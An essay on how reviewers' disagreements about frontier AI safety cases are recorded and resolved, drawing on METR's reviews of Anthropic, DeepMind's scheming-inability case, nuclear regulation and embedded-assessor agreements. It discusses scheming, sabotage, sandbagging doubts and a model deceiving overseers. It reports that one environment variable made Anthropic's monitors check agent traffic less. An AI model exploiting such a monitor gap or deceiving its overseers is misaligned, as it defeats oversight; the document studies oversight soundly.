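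Anthropic has a partial defence. Replacing one junior researcher is much easier than automating all AI research, so someone could give the first a 40% chance and the second almost none. But the argument would then depend on how much easier it is, which the *Risk Report* doesn't estimate.

It is also hard to know what the five positive answers would have meant if they had not changed. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many would count against the model, saying only that it would expect "many affirmative responses" for a model that had crossed the threshold. Without a preset number, nobody can say whether the five changed answers affected the decision, so both sides can keep their own views of the follow-up.

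### An updated review of a report that had not yet changed

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original assesses the *Risk Report* as it stood that day. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the description of the missing answer and add the word "modest", so it drops those two objections and has no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence.

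Correcting the description doesn't make the survey more informative. The updated review still has four significant objections to Anthropic's reasoning, two about the survey and two about steps 2 and 3. METR still considers the evidence inadequate.

METR recommends the original review, as it did with its earlier pair of reviews. There is more reason to follow that advice here because METR gave credit for edits it expected Anthropic to make, whereas in March it had seen the revised text. Until Anthropic made those edits, someone comparing the public report with the updated review would have found METR satisfied with a sentence that was still wrong. METR did state in a footnote that it assumed Anthropic would make the edits, and it listed both removed objections in an appendix.

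### Evidence from after the release

METR agreed that the risk was very low largely because of evidence that emerged after Anthropic released the model. METR had run its own evaluations, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR says that without this evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have graded some objections "critical" if the answers had not been good enough. The grades in its table therefore depend partly on facts outside Anthropic's argument.

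METR had also relied partly on the model's public record in its March review of the sabotage case.

Evidence gathered after a model's release can rightly be used to judge how dangerous the model is now, but it can't show that the release was justified. If a building's owner opens a lift without testing the brake, a month of safe journeys is a reason to think the lift is sound, but the first passengers still took a risk that nobody had checked.

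Some invented numbers show how much the date can matter. Suppose that, on the day of release, a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can automate research in some important field. If it can, there is an 80% chance that someone will credibly report this within three months. If it can't, there will be no such report. After three months without one, the probability that the model has the ability is:

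(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.02

The reviewer can now reasonably say 2%, but the people who decided on the release had only the 10% to go on. The people who decide on the next model will be in the same position, because it won't have a public record on its first day either.

The calculation depends heavily on the 80%, which differs between risks. A company that had automated its research with a public model would have trouble keeping that secret and might well advertise it, whereas a model that succeeded at sabotage would have hidden what it did. A few quiet weeks are therefore better evidence about automated research than about sabotage. They are also weaker evidence about what happens inside Anthropic, which uses its models before the public does.

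METR's verdict on the claim that the risk is very low could be recorded like this:

| Evidence METR took into account | When it became available | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original *Risk Report* | Staff survey completed by the release | Would probably disagree |
| The above, plus details Anthropic shared privately | Shared with METR after the release | Risk looks lower, but still not convinced |
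| The above, plus METR's evaluations and months of public use | After the release | Agree |

METR gives all of this information in its prose, but its own table has only the last verdict, "agree".

The middle row needs two dates, one for when Anthropic produced the evidence and one for when METR received it. Anthropic gave METR examples of the mistakes Opus 4.6 makes, along with other internal results. If Anthropic already had these in early February, its decision was better supported than its report suggests. METR's review records that METR received Anthropic's main supplementary document on 6 March, but not when Anthropic produced each piece of evidence in it.

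Reviewers can also state which evidence their verdict covers. In September 2026, outside reviewers assessed Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised expertise needed to develop and use new chemical or biological weapons. Based on public evidence, they agreed that the finding was probably right, and they set out their concerns separately. They added that evaluation at this level would probably not be thorough enough for more powerful models.

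### Three reviewers and two premises

A panel of reviewers can contradict itself even if every member is consistent. Suppose three people review a simplified version of Anthropic's argument with two premises:

- *p*: the model can't fully automate AI research.
- *q*: a model that can't do this poses very little risk from automated R&D.

The argument succeeds only if both premises are true.

| | *p* | *q* | Does the argument succeed? |
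|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

By two votes to one, the panel accepts each premise and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* explains it with three judges who must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant did so only if the contract prohibited a certain action and the defendant took it anyway. There may be a majority for each of these points while a different majority finds no breach.

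A cleverer voting rule won't help. The philosophers List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule for combining judgements on connected questions like these can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for any combination of consistent individual judgements.
- It counts every member equally.
- It decides every proposition in the same way, looking only at who accepts that proposition.
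- It always gives a complete and consistent set of collective judgements.

The table above is enough to prove this for three reviewers. Under the second and third conditions, the rule can depend only on how many reviewers accept a proposition. Two reviewers accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept that *p* and *q* are not both true. The panel therefore has to accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it holds that *p* is false and also that *p* and *q* are both true, which is also a contradiction.

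A panel has to give up one of the conditions, and its choice can determine the outcome. The argument passes if the panel votes on the premises and deduces the conclusion, but fails if it votes only on the conclusion. The panel could also accept only what all three reviewers accept, but it would then reach no decision on either premise. That is tolerable if the developer has the burden of proof, because an undecided claim then counts as unestablished.

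If the panel publishes only its conclusion, the developer learns that it lost by two votes to one but not why. The two critics may seem to share an objection, although each accepts the premise that the other rejects. Better tests of the model's abilities might persuade Reviewer 3 and reverse the result, but they would not persuade Reviewer 2, who wants an argument about partial automation.

Publishing only the votes on the premises would be more misleading. Each premise has majority support, so readers would infer that the panel found the argument sound, when two of its three members think it fails. The full table takes four lines and avoids both mistakes.

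Even that table leaves out the kind of position METR took in May. Reviewers 2 and 3 reject the argument, but they might still think the risk is very low for other reasons. A panel should therefore vote separately on whether the argument succeeds and whether its conclusion is true. Otherwise "two to one against" could mean that two reviewers think the model is dangerous, or that none do and two just reject the argument.

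### What an average conceals

Reviewers can express finer disagreements with probabilities than with "yes" or "no", but first they have to agree on what the percentage measures. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares the problem to weather forecasting. If a forecaster who predicts sun is right 95% of the time, the 95% describes the forecaster's reliability and is separate from the content of the forecast. Similarly, two reviewers who both write "5%" may not agree, because one may mean the probability of a catastrophe and the other the probability that the argument for safety is wrong.

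Suppose the reviewers do mean the same thing, and that a catastrophe requires the model to have some dangerous ability. Each reviewer estimates the probability that the model has the ability and the probability of a catastrophe if it does.

| | Model has the ability | Catastrophe if it does | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Reviewer B | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Average | 26% | 10% | 2.6% |

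Reporting only the 2.6% would make the panel's view look moderate, but neither reviewer holds a moderate view. They disagree only about whether the model has the ability. A better test of that ability might settle the disagreement, while more work on the second estimate would be wasted.

The type of average also matters. The ordinary mean of 0.2% and 5% is 2.6%, but the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1%. If the developer had set its limit at 2%, it could release the model using the geometric mean but not the ordinary mean, even though no one's beliefs had changed.

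Two reviewers can agree exactly on the overall risk while disagreeing on every estimate behind it. If the risk is the product of two probabilities, and one reviewer estimates them at 2% and 50% while the other estimates 50% and 2%, both arrive at 1%. Averaging their overall estimates gives 1%, but averaging their estimates of each probability first gives 26% and 26%, which multiply to almost 7%. This is the numerical version of the panel that accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion.

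Small differences in confidence can also matter when an argument has many parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* works through a fragment with seven components and finds that each needs about 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. Suppose one reviewer gives each component 99.3% and another gives each 98%. They differ by only 1.3 percentage points on each component, but multiplying the second reviewer's figures gives only about 87% for the whole, so only the first reviewer would pass the fragment by the 95% standard.

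### Asking a panel for estimates in rounds

The same paper proposes a more structured way to get such numbers, based on the Delphi method. Experts first give their estimates separately, then see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. This repeats for several rounds.

In this version, the "experts" were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now long-outdated model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process stopped when the standard deviation of their estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

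The researchers tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The model's estimates were better calibrated than the site's human forecasts, meaning that events given a 70% chance, for instance, happened closer to 70% of the time. The copies also tended to disagree more on the questions they got wrong, although the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). If that result holds up, the spread of a panel's estimates is useful information, and a record should include it along with the average.

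When the researchers applied the method to objections in a safety case about cyberattacks, repeated runs gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. They consider this a strength because others can reproduce the figures. Reproducibility is useful, but copies of one model could repeat a mistake just as reliably.

The weighting is also questionable. Experts see each other's answers so that they can change their minds, but this formula gives the most weight to those who don't. An expert who revises an estimate in round two because of a good point would count for less than one who ignored the point.

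The stopping rule would also work badly for rare catastrophes. Its margin of ten percentage points is sensible for estimates near 50%, but Reviewers A and B, at 0.2% and 5%, would already be well within it. The process would record a consensus even though their estimates differ by a factor of 25. A rule based on ratios would detect that disagreement, but it would still miss the one between the pair who both said 1% for opposite reasons, unless the panel estimated each premise separately.

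The researchers expect a mixed panel to do better, where human experts review the model's estimates and reasons and add recent information and their own judgement. The final figures would be harder to reproduce, but the panel could explain which premise its members disagreed about.

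## Accepting a case while objections remain open

A panel that knows exactly where its members disagree must still decide whether the system may go ahead. Some objections remain open in most safety cases, so engineers and regulators have worked out conditions for proceeding despite them.

### Residual doubts

In Assurance 2.0, a residual doubt is a possible defeater that the developer can't eliminate or mitigate. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that can withstand two faults. Experience suggests this is enough, but a third fault could always occur. The developer estimates the risk, which is the likelihood of a failure multiplied by the severity of its consequences, and someone decides whether to accept it.

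Bloomfield and Rushby point out that developers ignore residual doubts when they check whether an argument is sound. The argument then gives them confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, but only because they have set aside the doubts that might expose some. They can justify this only if they have assessed the risk from those doubts and found it insignificant.

There is a limit to how much harm the ignored doubts can do to the conclusion. The top claim must be true if the argument leaves nothing out, the evidence establishes what it is supposed to, and every reasoning step applies to this system. It can be false only if at least one of these conditions fails, so:

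P(top claim is false) ≤ P(something is missing) + P(the evidence misleads) + P(a step doesn't apply)

The possibility of a third fault belongs in the first term. The second covers small but systematic weaknesses in a type of evidence. For example, a program that checks code may raise alarms that have to be reviewed by people, who make mistakes. The third covers reasoning steps. Bloomfield and Rushby might accept a residual doubt about a step whose written justification is unconvincing, but if someone suspects that the step itself is wrong, they require the developer to investigate and eliminate the doubt.

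That rule would exclude many of the most important objections to AI safety cases. For example, DeepMind's reviewers doubted that poor results on its proxy tasks showed a lack of stealth in deployment. Because they were questioning whether this step in the argument was right, DeepMind could not simply have declared their doubt residual under Assurance 2.0.

Bloomfield and Rushby sort the remaining doubts by risk:

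- **Significant:** one such doubt is enough to exceed the threshold for concern. The developer has to eliminate or mitigate it.
- **Minor:** one such doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. If the developer can keep the total below the threshold, the doubts are "manageable".
- **Negligible:** even many such doubts together stay below the threshold.

Only negligible doubts and manageable minor ones may remain at the final assessment, but many small doubts can together add too much risk. Suppose the threshold is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure, and each alarm a person has dismissed adds a chance of 1 in 20,000. Ten dismissed alarms add at most 1 in 2,000, which is acceptable, but a hundred could add 1 in 200, which is five times the threshold.

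For now, Bloomfield and Rushby leave the risks and the threshold to "best-efforts expert review". This works reasonably well for sensor failures, where engineers have records to consult. Reviewers have a much harder time with a doubt such as whether a model deliberately did badly on a test, because nobody has a failure rate for that. Without an estimate of the risk, a developer can't show that it is below the threshold.

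### DeepMind's open defeaters

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* applies the same idea to reviewing. For a safety-critical system, any defeater still in the case should be a residual doubt whose risk someone has assessed, communicated and accepted. The reviewers suggest that outsiders estimate the risk before reading the developer's estimate, so that it doesn't influence them.

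DeepMind published many of its own defeaters but, according to the reviewers, neither quantified the risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Readers could therefore see possible flaws in the argument but couldn't tell how serious they were or which risks anyone had accepted.

The reviewers also write that residual risks "cannot be accepted" if a case has unmitigated defeaters. Taken literally, this conflicts with Bloomfield and Rushby's definition of a residual doubt as one that the developer has been unable to mitigate. The reviewers probably mean that nobody can accept the risk from a defeater until someone has properly examined it. This rule is sensible and would still let a developer proceed with a well-understood doubt that it can't remove.

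### A table of eighteen defeaters

Several months later, some of the same people wrote their own safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). It is set in a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write some of its product code, and the safety case concerns the risk that the agent schemes. The case includes DeepMind's argument that the model lacks the abilities needed to scheme, but relies mainly on controls around the agent.

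Their table lists 18 defeaters and gives each one's category, target, description, status and severity. Four concern the controls, eleven concern the argument from inability, and three concern the structure of the case. These are some of the entries, with the wording shortened:

| Target | Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption that overseeing an AI is like overseeing an employee | It lacked evidence | Superseded | Low for the whole case |
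| One of the controls | There is no standard precedent for judging how well it should work | Acknowledged, unresolved | Moderate |
| "Basic situational awareness" | The term is too vague | Open | Moderate |
| Test results for stealth | The human baselines are noisy | Open, acknowledged | Moderate |
| Top claim, with its target of 1 in 10,000 | Nobody has derived the target or assessed confidence in it | Open | Moderate |
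| Claim that all residual risks are known | Using the agent may change how employees behave in unforeseeable ways | Open | High |

Of the 18 defeaters, 17 remain open in some form. The other was superseded because RobotCorp's safety case had adopted stricter mechanisms in place of the assumption that the defeater attacked. Six of the open defeaters have high severity, at least for the part of the argument they attack.

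Barrett and colleagues say that an unresolved defeater shows where the case needs more evidence or argument, so readers shouldn't treat it as evidence that the case will fail. They add that many of these defeaters would be fatal to an argument that relied on inability alone, but matter less when there are other safeguards.

Accepting the case with objections open is reasonable for the decision in Barrett and colleagues' example. As the work went on, they changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in the controls and the safety case. A company can make that investment with 17 open defeaters, because at this stage the defeaters are meant to show what the money should pay for. It couldn't use the same table to justify deployment. Barrett and colleagues say the case is too immature for an assessment of residual doubt, and they had counted unresolved defeaters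 among their reasons for calling DeepMind's case unsound. Readers therefore can't learn much from an entry's status unless they know which decision the case supports.

The severity column is more useful than a simple scale because some entries also state what could be done. A definition could fix the vague term. More evidence or better arguments wouldn't resolve unforeseeable changes in employees' behaviour, however, so waiting for further tests would achieve nothing. Someone would have to accept that risk, limit it by other means or decide against using the agent.

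The status column is less clear. It uses seven wordings, and the difference between "Open, acknowledged" and "Acknowledged, unresolved" is hard to see. The table also has no column for who would have to accept a remaining risk or by when. Barrett and colleagues plan to delete the argument from inability in a future version, which will remove the claims that eleven defeaters target. That is legitimate if the case no longer needs those claims, but the drop from 18 entries to seven won't mean that anyone has answered the objections.

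Their paper is mainly about another problem, that people may sign off a case they don't understand. They propose that the decision-maker write a "Personal Understanding Statement", claiming to understand the decision, the system and the safety argument well enough. The decision-maker would support this claim by showing that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they don't understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for these abilities, which could show whether the person accepting a case understands it, but they haven't yet tried them on anyone.

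### How Britain's nuclear regulator closes objections

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a formal way to accept a reactor design while objections remain open. In a Generic Design Assessment, it examines the design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. The process is voluntary and its result isn't legally binding, but a favourable one reduces the risk for whoever later wants to build the reactor.

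ONR grades its objections by what they require:

| Label | Meaning | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Query | ONR wants clarification or more information, and may not have found anything wrong | The company answers |
| Regulatory Observation | There may be a shortfall | The company submits a resolution plan and does new work |
| Regulatory Issue | There is a serious shortfall that could prevent acceptance | The company submits a resolution plan and does new work |
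| GDA Issue | A significant but resolvable concern is still open when the assessment ends | The company resolves it before ONR will consider permitting safety-related construction |
| Assessment Finding | The general case is good enough, but ONR will need more evidence later | The future operator resolves it during detailed design, procurement, construction or commissioning |

If the company answers a query poorly, ONR can turn the query into an observation or an issue. This lets reviewers ask a question without first claiming that the argument is wrong, which they cannot do with the GSN extension.

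A resolution plan describes the work the company intends to do and how long it should take, but the company can later choose a different solution. ONR publishes its observations, issues and assessment reports after removing commercial and security information.

*Selected Spent Fuel Interim Storage Technology ALARP Demonstration* (2020) is a published observation on the UK HPR1000 reactor design. In it, the regulator, ONR, questions whether the company had shown that its chosen method of storing spent fuel reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable. ONR sent it on 23 September 2020, asked for an acknowledgement by 14 October and wanted to agree a resolution plan by 30 October. The form has a reference number, lists an earlier related observation, and names seven technical topics affected by the problem. A later reader can therefore tell which specialists need to be involved and when the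 company was due to respond, neither of which appears in RobotCorp's table.

At the end of the assessment, ONR can accept the design, refuse it or give interim acceptance. Interim acceptance means ONR is confident that the reactor could be built and operated safely, but some GDA Issues remain. ONR will consider it only if the company has a credible plan and timetable for resolving each issue. For full acceptance, the company has to resolve them all. Assessment Findings can stay open even after full acceptance if resolving them depends on the site, the operator's choices or equipment not yet designed in detail.

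This works because ONR ties each kind of objection to a later step that it controls. A GDA Issue can stay open while the reactor is still a design, but it blocks safety-related construction. An AI developer could do the same by stating whether an objection must be resolved before further training, before staff use the model or before release. Some objections would have to be resolved much earlier than in the nuclear case, because a model may be dangerous during training, while a reactor can't hurt anyone until it is built.

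The British regulators are now trying to finish assessments within two years. ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations* says safety standards will not change and new guidance will replace the current guidance by spring 2027. The regulators plan to save time partly by requiring a stable design and a full set of documents at the start. That seems a good approach, since reviewers waste less effort on objections that the next version of the design would have removed.

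### Dissent inside the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two procedures for staff who disagree with the agency. One is for documents that managers haven't yet approved, and the other is for positions the agency already holds.

Under the NRC (2020) directive, an employee who disagrees with a draft can file a non-concurrence. Employees should first try to settle the matter informally. If that fails, they explain their objection on a form that is attached to the draft, so everyone who must approve the draft can read it. The manager responsible for signing the document either signs it or sends it back for more work. If the document goes to the commissioners, the form goes with it. NRC also has a procedure for signing a document before the non-concurrence process finishes, so an objection doesn't automatically stop a decision.

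An employee or contractor who disagrees with a position the agency has already adopted can submit a differing professional opinion. Under the NRC (2023) directive, a panel of employees who know the subject reviews the opinion and makes recommendations. A senior manager then decides, gives the submitter written reasons, and sets dates for any follow-up work. The submitter can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, in some cases, to the commissioners. NRC aimed to complete the first decision within 135 business days and an appeal within 77.

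In early 2026, NRC staff proposed changes to how the agency inspects nuclear power plants. According to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026), the changes could cut direct inspection hours under the main programme by 38%. The staff also proposed changing how inspectors decide whether a problem is "more than minor", which affects whether it becomes a formal finding. Someone at the agency filed a non-concurrence about this screening.

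The NRC staff told the commissioners in their paper that they had "considered an alternative view expressed through a non-concurrence". Under the 2020 directive, the objector's form should have gone to the commissioners with the paper. On 26 March, NRC (2026) announced that it had approved updates to its reactor oversight. By 23 June, the agency had added the new screening to its inspection manual, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Inspectors now use numerical thresholds and a set of questions early in the process, which NRC hopes will make their decisions more consistent.

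The objection led to a decision, which took effect. But the record ends with the word "considered", which doesn't show whether the staff changed the proposal, showed that the objector was mistaken, or decided that the benefits outweighed the problem. In a safety case, the first two would resolve the objection, while the third would make it a residual doubt. A record of disagreement should state which of these happened. Since the screening is now an established position, an employee who still objects could submit a differing professional opinion.

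NRC has since made both procedures faster. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that a non-concurrence used to take 59 business days and should now take 11 to 15. The target for a differing professional opinion has fallen from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Staff now first check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue, and they work full-time on a case until they finish it. They also rank objections by importance to safety and give the more important ones more resources.

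Mike King, NRC's executive director for operations, said that many of the disputes had not been very significant for safety and that the changes won't make reviews less thorough. In two trials of the new process, the agency finished in an average of 7.5 days. The process can therefore be quick, but two cases are too few to tell whether it is as good at finding mistakes as the old one. NRC has about ten cases a year at most, so it could check by having someone review a few of them again without a deadline.

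The ranking could cause trouble when the dispute is about significance. An employee may object because colleagues have underestimated a risk. If the people who rank the objection share the colleagues' view, they will give it the least attention. This applies to both METR's grades and RobotCorp's severity column. A simple precaution would be to record the objector's own grade beside the official one and have someone new look at the case if the two are far apart.

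### What BAE Systems didn't say about the Nimrod

A customer can't accept a risk that the developer hasn't disclosed. Failure to disclose risk was one of many flaws in the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that a hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel.

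BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team had drawn up the safety case, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. BAE had labelled some hazards "Open" and others "Unclassified". For many of these it gave only a vague recommendation of "further work".

According to the *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression at the 2004 handover meetings that it had finished the job properly. The report found that BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open or unclassified, and that the customer's representatives were "lulled into a false sense of security".

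BAE could reasonably have left hazards open if it had told the project team which ones. The team could then have paid for more work, restricted the aircraft or knowingly accepted the risk. Because BAE kept the scale of the problem quiet, the team took on the risks without deciding to. Even with full disclosure, nobody could have made an informed decision to accept the unclassified hazards, because their risk had not been assessed.

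The Ministry of Defence, as the customer, was also at fault. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the ministry accepted the work with little review or challenge, and quotes the official review's complaint that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". One obvious question was how many hazards were still open. The first page of a safety case should give that number and list the most serious open hazards, and anyone receiving the case should have to sign for each listed hazard individually.

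Even full disclosure might not have saved the aircraft, because a list of open items helps only with dangers that someone has recognised and described correctly. The safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers", according to the review as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. But a customer who learned that much of the work was unfinished would have had good reason to examine the rest.

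### Who has to prove what

While a dispute is open, the side without the burden of proof gets its way. An unresolved objection therefore delays a release if the developer has to show that the system is safe, but not if the objector has to show that it is dangerous.

The best argument for putting the burden on the developer concerns the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the system is unsafe, *H* the cost of releasing an unsafe system, and *D* the cost of holding back a safe one. Releasing it has the lower expected cost only if:

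*pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*, so *p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If a disaster would be 99 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should wait unless *p* is below 1%. At 5%, the system is very probably safe, but the developer should still wait. An objector therefore only needs to show that the developer hasn't got the probability below 1%, not that the system is dangerous. When the two outcomes are similarly bad, as they may be for a minor update to a harmless product, there is much less reason to favour the objector.

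The developer also knows more about the system and can run tests that outsiders can't. ONR therefore makes the company demonstrate that its design is safe, and can refuse acceptance without proving that the reactor would fail. The reviewers of DeepMind's case apply the same burden of proof to definitions. DeepMind had said that society should decide which harms are severe, and the reviewers replied that until society does, DeepMind must state what scale of harm its case covers.

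However, a developer can't be expected to disprove every conceivable objection, especially now that a language model can write hundreds in an afternoon. Splitting the burden would be fairer. The objector would have to say which part of the argument is wrong, why, and how this could affect the decision. Once an objection meets that standard, the developer would have to resolve it or get an authorized person to accept it as a residual doubt. ONR's labels already work somewhat like this. A query needs no justification and places little burden on the company, but ONR has to identify a serious shortfall before it raises an issue that could block acceptance.

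After a decision, the burden of proof often shifts to anyone who wants to reopen it. ONR says it won't reassess parts of a design it has already accepted unless something changes. An NRC employee with a differing professional opinion has to persuade managers to abandon an established position. Without some such protection, nobody could rely on a decision long enough to build anything. But the amount of protection should depend on how quickly the system changes, and an AI model can be out of date within months.

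### When an accepted case has to reopen

Anyone who accepts a case with open objections is relying on certain conditions staying the same. An expiry date is the simplest way to make sure someone checks them. ONR's acceptance of a reactor design lasts ten years, though new information can call it into question sooner. RobotCorp's top claim lasts three months. If the company moves to a new version of the model in that time, the agent loses its permission to merge code until the company revalidates the safety case.

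The case needs to list the events that would undermine it as well as a date, because something could change the day after approval. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assessors end with a "sentencing statement" that explains their judgement and includes the evidence that could disprove it. Writing this down before the decision matters because people under pressure to keep a system running can usually find a reason why a new problem doesn't count.

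Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists "load-bearing" claims that must stay true for its conclusion to apply to later models. METR wanted to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale in a way that might give it more opportunities for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. Another company might have weaker safeguards. One of the report's eight pathways is sabotage of research at other AI developers, and METR thought the case against that pathway would be substantially weaker if the claim stopped being true.

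METR agreed that the pathway added little risk at the time, but objected that the report could still be applied after the facts behind that judgement had changed. Anthropic had included such a claim in its 2025 pilot report, so leaving it out removed a warning that readers used to have. METR graded this as a significant issue, and it was still open in the March version of the review.

The proposed condition is better than a general promise to review the case if circumstances change, because it specifies a particular event. Anthropic is also well placed to notice that event, since it should know its largest customers. But "major" and "at scale" are vague. Anthropic and METR could agree in advance on a list of companies, a level of use, and how soon Anthropic has to reassess the pathway after a company reaches that level. They would also need to decide whether the conclusion still applies in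 the meantime, which it shouldn't if the developer has the burden of proof.

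## Who settles a dispute and who may publish it

An objection has little effect if nobody has to answer it, or if the people it concerns cannot read it. Britain's nuclear regulator can insist on an answer because it can refuse to accept a reactor design. An outside reviewer of an AI company usually has no such power and depends on the rights the company has agreed to.

In autumn 2026 people began to argue publicly about those agreements. Anthropic had pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged something similar. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for scheming), Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

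An embedded assessor works inside a company, on the company's own systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a flaw that METR found this way during a pilot at Anthropic. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, made Anthropic's software misclassify traffic from its own AI agents, and its monitors were then much less likely to check that traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A company may not want such a finding made public, so the terms for publishing it are important.

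### Three sets of terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in some detail. Apollo Research's terms appear partly in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and partly in a thread that the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The table compares both sets of terms with those of METR's review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

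| | METR with Anthropic, early 2026 | Apollo with OpenAI, November 2026 | Transluce with OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The whole risk report, including passages withheld from the public, and private answers to questions | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems; approved employees | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; raw chains of thought; selected evaluations; safety case documents |
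| Control of the report | Anthropic could veto publication | Apollo plans two public reports, and OpenAI can request redactions | Transluce has editorial control, and OpenAI can request redactions |
| What may stay out of it | The withheld passages and the details of some private answers | Confidential information, and some facts learned from employees | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
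| What the reviewer can say about the limits | Whether the withheld passages affected its disagreements | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities within that run.

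Money is less of a problem here than one might expect. Bowman reported in 2025 that METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic, and Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. But OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team. It can screen them on the ordinary grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but a company could also use this kind of approval to keep out a persistent critic.

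The last row of the table matters most for interpreting a published review. If OpenAI removes the evidence for a conclusion, readers can still learn that evidence is missing and how much the conclusion depended on it. Apollo Research calls this a "meta-transparency" right and considers it essential to the agreement.

### Vetoes and redactions

Anthropic didn't use its veto against METR's review, whose February version contained more than twenty objections. But an unused veto can still affect the record, because a reviewer who wants the review published has a reason to soften it. Readers can't tell whether that happened.

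If companies use their vetoes, the published reviews become a biased sample. Suppose reviewers write ten reviews, six of them favourable, and companies block two of the four critical ones. The public then sees eight reviews, 75% of them favourable, compared with 60% of the original ten.

Announcing a review before it starts is a partial remedy. Transluce published its terms in November, before its six weeks of access were due to begin in early December, and Apollo has promised two reports. If one of these never appears, people will know to ask what happened.

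*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that contracts could go as far as an exit clause, which would in effect give a developer a veto by letting it withdraw before the findings come out. Embedded assessments are voluntary, and a company that lets evaluators in takes on legal and reputational risks it could avoid by refusing, so an exit clause might persuade more companies to take part. But readers would lose the reviews they most need. A contract with an exit clause should at least let the evaluator say that the developer withdrew.

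METR used another arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It first wrote a private report for each participating developer. It then wrote the public report and controlled its text, but could include as evidence only the non-public information that the developers had approved for disclosure.

Most people involved accept that some redaction is necessary but disagree about the grounds for it. More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Some signatories, such as Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, run evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in strong rights for evaluators.

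By that standard, the terms Transluce accepted are loose. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", and nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Apollo has better protection on this point, because OpenAI can't ask it to remove something just for being unfavourable. Both assessors can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to request fewer.

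The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. It adds that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Under its terms, Transluce could find that an unreleased OpenAI model deceives its overseers and be unable to tell the public. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the unredacted findings, so the objection would still be on record. A ban that expired when the model was released, or after a fixed number of months, would protect OpenAI's product plans almost as well.

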